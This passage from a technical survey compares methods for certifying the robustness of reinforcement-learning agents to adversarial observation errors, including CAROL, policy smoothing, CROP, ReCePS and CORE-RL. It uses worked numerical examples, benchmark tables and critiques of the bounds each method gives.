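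CAROL's agents did well in ordinary tests. The table compares them with agents from MBPO, the algorithm CAROL builds on, and SA-PPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues that limits how much the policy can change under noise. The MAD attack looks for the observation that changes the action most.

| Robot | MBPO, no attack | MBPO, attack | SA-PPO, attack | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
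| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,214 | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,327 | 5,697 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 3,232 | 5,822 | 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 4,444 | 3,784 | 3,774 |

CAROL does much better than MBPO on Ant, although SA-PPO does almost as well without a certificate for the whole reward. Like PGD, MAD doesn't account for how much each change of action lowers the reward, so it is a weak test of the worst case. Each training step takes about twice as long with CAROL as with MBPO.

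### Complex dynamics and camera images

Wendl and colleagues obtained formal guarantees only for systems with up to six state variables and known equations. They report that no existing toolbox can compute reachable sets for MuJoCo's walking robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they therefore tested SA-PC with 200 trajectories under random noise and 50 under MAD. Its worst returns were better than those of the comparison agents, even without noise. These tests give only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a stronger attack might lower it further. Training SA-PC for ten episodes took 344 seconds, compared with 45 for standard DDPG and 134 for training on MAD attacks.

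With camera images, a set quickly becomes too large as it passes through a big vision network. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, leave the vision network unchanged and compress its output to 32 numbers. They pass a zonotope around those numbers through the small network that chooses a robot arm's actions, and penalise the width of the resulting set of actions. They do not use a critic or bound the reward.

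The test shifted the camera by up to 1 millimetre along each axis and rotated it by up to 1 degree about each. For every training method, Huang and colleagues measured how much a random shift changed the arm's commands, and computed a limit on this change that holds with at least 99% probability for a new starting position and camera shift. Across three seeds, the median limit was 0.191 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.138 after training on attacks and 0.111 after set-based training. These figures are based on the actions themselves, so they show that penalising a set's width can change an agent's behaviour as well as make it easier to analyse.

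The zonotopes remained loose, however. They were typically about 16 times wider than the largest change an attack produced after set-based training, and more than 500 times wider after training with the other methods. Huang and colleagues also tried passing sets through all 1,024 outputs of the vision network without compressing them. Training made these sets narrow, but the robot no longer performed the task reliably, so a narrow action set, like a narrow critic range, does not show that an agent is useful.

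*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) tries to make reachability analysis part of learning. It computes reachable sets for systems in which both the dynamics and the controller may be neural networks. The calculation is differentiable, so a training algorithm or a planner can adjust its choices to shrink the sets or keep them away from obstacles. As with CAROL, a guarantee about a learned model applies to the real robot only if the analysis also covers the model's errors. Wendl and colleagues have the same problem with hand-written equations, and point to methods that choose a model whose reachable sets contain all the measurements from the real system.

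## Reward certificates from sampled noise

Researchers can also bound an agent's reward without a critic or equations for the environment, by running the agent many times with random noise of a known size added to every observation. This technique, called randomized smoothing, comes from image classification. If the added noise is large compared with the sensor errors, the errors barely change the distribution of what the agent observes, so they cannot change its reward much. Ordinary test runs are not enough for a bound because they show only how the agent performs under the errors that happened to occur.

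### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to whole episodes. At each step, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of its observation and acts on the result. An adversary adds errors e₁, e₂, … whose total size over the episode is limited:

√(‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

The adversary can save this budget for the moments when an error does the most harm. Suppose that, without the adversary, the smoothed agent's total reward reaches a threshold τ with probability at least p. Under any errors within the budget, the probability is then at least

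Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For example, suppose σ = B = 0.2 and the smoothed agent reaches τ in 9,540 of 10,000 episodes. A standard calculation then gives p ≥ 0.95 with 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645 and B/σ = 1, the guaranteed probability is Φ(0.645), or about 74%. Doubling B to 0.4 lowers it to 36%.

A budget B for the whole episode allows smaller errors in each entry than its size suggests. If each of d entries can be off by ε at each of T steps, the budget has to be ε√(dT). In cartpole, with 4 entries and 200 steps, B = 0.2 covers errors of only about 0.007 per entry. For an 84 × 84 image and 100 steps, errors of 1/255 per pixel require B ≈ 3.3. To keep the example's guarantee above 50% at that budget, σ would have to be about 2, twice the full brightness range.

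A one-step game shows where the formula comes from. The agent earns τ if the first entry of its noisy observation is below some limit and nothing otherwise, and it succeeds with probability p when there is no adversary. An adversary that raises this entry by B, or B/σ standard deviations, lowers the probability of success to exactly the bound. Kumar and colleagues proved that no adversary can do more damage than this in any longer game. The standard proof for image classifiers does not cover longer games, because an adversary can infer some of the added noise from the agent's actions and adapt its later errors.

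Applying the formula to many reward thresholds gives a lower bound on the average reward. Suppose rewards are never negative, and the smoothed agent earns at least 100 with probability 99% and at least 200 with probability 95%. With B = σ, these probabilities fall to 91% and 74%, so the average reward is at least 100 × 0.91 + 100 × 0.74 = 165.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on cartpole, MountainCar, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In cartpole and one-point Pong, the certified average for the smoothed agent was higher than the score an ordinary agent achieved under attack. Their attack on the smoothed agent did much less damage than the certificate allowed for, which could mean the certificate is loose or the attack is weak.

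The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. The formula allows for a game in which one early error ruins every later reward. In Pong, each point depends only slightly on the previous one, but the certificate does not account for this.

### CROP: averaged Q-values and a search over actions

*CROP* limits the errors at each step to a 2-norm of ε. Its first method replaces a DQN's values with a smoothed Q-function, the average of the network's output over many noisy copies of the observation. The agent takes the action with the highest average.

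Suppose the network's values lie between 0 and 10, σ = 0.1, and the two best actions average 8 and 5. As fractions of the range, these are 0.8 and 0.5. An error of size ε can shift Φ⁻¹ of each fraction by at most ε/σ. With ε = 0.02, the first value is therefore at least 7.4 and the second at most 5.8, so the agent's choice cannot change. The two bounds meet at

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.5)) ≈ 0.042,

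which is the certified radius for this state. More smoothing makes the values less sensitive to errors but also brings them closer together, so a larger σ does not always increase the radius. Nobody knows a trained network's exact range in advance, so *CROP* estimates it from a set of states and clips any output that falls outside.

The bounds of 7.4 and 5.8 apply to the critic's estimates. The next method uses them only to determine which actions are possible, and takes the rewards from the environment. When ε is below the smallest radius along an episode, no error changes any action, so the reward stays the same. When ε passes the radius at a state, another action becomes possible there, and the program explores the episodes that follow from it. If the original episode yields a reward of 10 and the first new branch, at ε = 0.04, yields 7, the certified reward is 10 for ε below 0.04 and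 7 from 0.04 until the next branch appears.

Like the exhaustive search by Oikarinen and colleagues, this search needs a deterministic environment and can grow exponentially. Each radius also holds only with a stated confidence, so the chance that at least one radius is wrong increases with the number of states in the tree.

A third method adds noise once per step, as in policy smoothing, and certifies the total reward over H steps in two ways. With H = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the ratio ε√H/σ is 1. The percentile bound guarantees that the median reward under attack is no lower than the 16th percentile without attack. The expectation bound subtracts 0.8 times the range of possible total rewards, so an agent that averages 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 is guaranteed an average of only 10. The proofs assume the errors are fixed before the episode, but the theorem from Kumar and colleagues supports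 the same percentile calculation for an adaptive adversary.

*CROP* compares these bounds with the rewards agents earned under PGD attacks in Freeway and Pong. The percentile bound was much tighter than the expectation bound. For a wide range of ε, the search certified exactly the reward that the agent earned under attack, which means that this reward is the worst case. In Pong, however, the search certified a nonzero reward only for small σ and small ε. Some agents with equal scores under attack had very different certificates.

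### ReCePS: bounding the average directly

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the smoothed agent's average reward without dividing it into thresholds. Errors change the probability of each possible episode, but a limit on the errors also limits how much the distribution over episodes can change. *ReCePS* measures this change with an f-divergence, a type of distance between distributions, and finds the lowest average reward that any distribution within the limit could give.

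One such distance is total variation, which is at most 0.38 when B = σ. An adversary could therefore turn at most 38% of episodes from successes into failures, so a success rate of 95% would fall to no less than 57%. This guarantee is weaker than the 74% from the Gaussian formula because a limit on total variation also allows distributions that no observation error can produce. For 2-norm budgets, Mu and colleagues use another divergence, which can be adjusted to give a tighter bound.

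The calculation reduces to a convex optimisation over two numbers. ReCePS uses 1,000 episodes to choose them and 10,000 new ones to compute the bound with 99% confidence. In Freeway and cartpole, ReCePS certified higher average rewards than policy smoothing as the budget grew, although the difference was smaller at larger σ. For cartpole, the calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 seconds for policy smoothing.

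Mu and colleagues also argue that their bound is always at least as tight in theory, but this cannot hold with unlimited episodes. If the reward in the one-step game falls steadily as the noisy entry rises, an adversary reaches the policy-smoothing bound at every threshold at once. In that case, no valid method that uses only the distribution of rewards can certify a higher average. Any advantage must come from how a method handles a limited number of episodes.

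The margin for sampling error can greatly change the guarantee. If a smoothed agent succeeds in all 10,000 episodes and B = 2σ, a margin that covers every threshold at once is 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence and gives a guarantee of 58%. An exact calculation for the single threshold gives 92%. The effect of the wider margin grows with B/σ, which fits both patterns in the experiments, although Mu and colleagues attribute the second to more variable rewards at large σ.

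### Certificates for risk-averse users

An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to the exponential utility

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0,

where R is the total reward. If R is 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the average is 9, but the utility for β = −0.5 is about 4.5. The utility never exceeds the average, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the average reward.

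The certificates assume that the adversary changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof justifies this for budgets measured in the 1-norm or 2-norm, the norms used in the experiments. The paper states the result for every finite p-norm, but with p = 4 an adversary can gain by spreading its errors over several observations. A budget of 1 then allows either one error of 1, which has a 2-norm of 1, or sixteen errors of 0.5, which have a combined 2-norm of 2.

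The experiments cover a simulated lunar lander, cartpole and a machine that wears out. Li, Panda and Xiang found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised their certified rewards, including the certified average, especially for large budgets, but too much caution lowered them again. In the machine task, a cautious agent does maintenance earlier, so it is more likely to make the same decision when a sensor misreads the wear. The printed algorithm applies the exponential at every step instead of once to the total reward. If the software does the same, the reported certificates describe a different quantity.

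### Testing the original agent

Every certificate so far covers an agent that smooths its observations or Q-values, and smoothing can reduce performance. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65%. The paper therefore deploys the original policy and uses the certificate only to check that policy's smoothness.

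The guarantee for the smoothed agent does not carry over to the original agent. Suppose an actor makes a fatal mistake whenever its observation falls within a very narrow band. Added noise almost always moves the observation out of the band, so the smoothed agent rarely fails, but the original agent fails every time its observation is in the band. The one exception is when the real sensors already add independent Gaussian noise with a known σ, because the original agent then operates as a smoothed agent.

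*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests the original agent using only its actions, so a buyer can assess it without seeing the network. The method adds noise to observations and actions and runs 10,000 episodes at each noise setting. An episode fails if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. The agent passes if the upper confidence limit on its failure probability is at most 5%. The results for nine noise settings hold simultaneously with 90% confidence.

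Whether an agent passes depends heavily on the type of noise. In a navigation task, the best of four agents passed without noise, failing in 2.9% of episodes. Its failure rate rose to 25% with uniform observation noise at a level of 0.05 and to 39% with Gaussian noise at the same level. Under an attack limited to 0.06, the rate was again 2.9%. If all these levels use the same scale, the attack was far from the worst case, since random errors within its limit caused many more failures.

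The reward bounds were very loose. The same agent averaged 21.7 without noise, but its certified average was −278. The formula subtracts a margin proportional to the assumed range of possible rewards, and a margin of 300 implies a range of 20,000. Reducing the margin to 10 by sampling alone would take 900 times as many episodes, whereas assuming a realistic range would shrink it without more episodes.

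### Comparison with critic ranges

| Method | Errors covered | Agent covered | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic range | any in the perturbation set, at one step | original | critic's estimate |
| Policy smoothing | any within a 2-norm budget for the episode | with added noise | chance of reaching τ, or average reward |
| CROP search | any up to ε at each step | with averaged Q-values | total reward |
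| ReCePS | any within a budget for the episode | with added noise | average reward |
| Risk-sensitive certificate | any within a budget, placed in the first observation | with added noise | exponential utility |
| CORE-RL | random noise or a specific attack, as tested | original | failure probability and average reward |

The sampled certificates bound rewards that the environment actually gave, so critic error does not affect them. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with the guarantee from Lütjens and colleagues, which is about the network's own Q-values.

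A sound critic range always holds, whereas a certificate with 95% confidence comes from a procedure that may give a wrong bound up to 5% of the time. The 95% is separate from the 74% in the first example, which is the agent's guaranteed chance of success if the certificate is right.

All the sampling methods need an environment to run in, but not its equations. If they run in a simulator, the guarantee applies to that simulator. CROP's search must also be able to return to earlier states and try other actions. Computing a critic range requires no environment, but converting it into a bound on reward requires a model.

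Unlike a critic range, a reward certificate requires running episodes. At the speeds Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 episodes take about half an hour for cartpole and almost four hours for Freeway. A physical robot with 20-second episodes would need 56 hours. The number of episodes needed also grows quickly with the budget B. If a smoothed agent never fails in testing, guaranteeing a 50% chance of success with 95% confidence takes 131 episodes for B = 2σ and about 95,000 for B = 4σ.

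### When two methods disagree about a threshold

In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, a verifier can prove that a perfect noise-free critic's value estimate stays above τ = 90, while no valid certificate for the return under constant noise can exceed 0. Both results are correct. They differ because only the return includes repeated mistakes.

Sampling can certify a high average reward even when a worst-case bound on the critic's value fails. Suppose an agent's reward averages 95 over its usual starting states, but one start in a thousand leads to a reward of 20, and the critic predicts this correctly. A verifier will refute the claim that the critic's value is at least 90 in every starting state, but enough sampled episodes can still certify an average reward above 90.

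Two tests of actual reward can also give different results for the same agent. The ordinary Humanoid agent that Zhang and colleagues attacked could pass a statistical test for an average reward of 5,000 under random noise, but no valid worst-case certificate could confirm that threshold for errors that include their attack.
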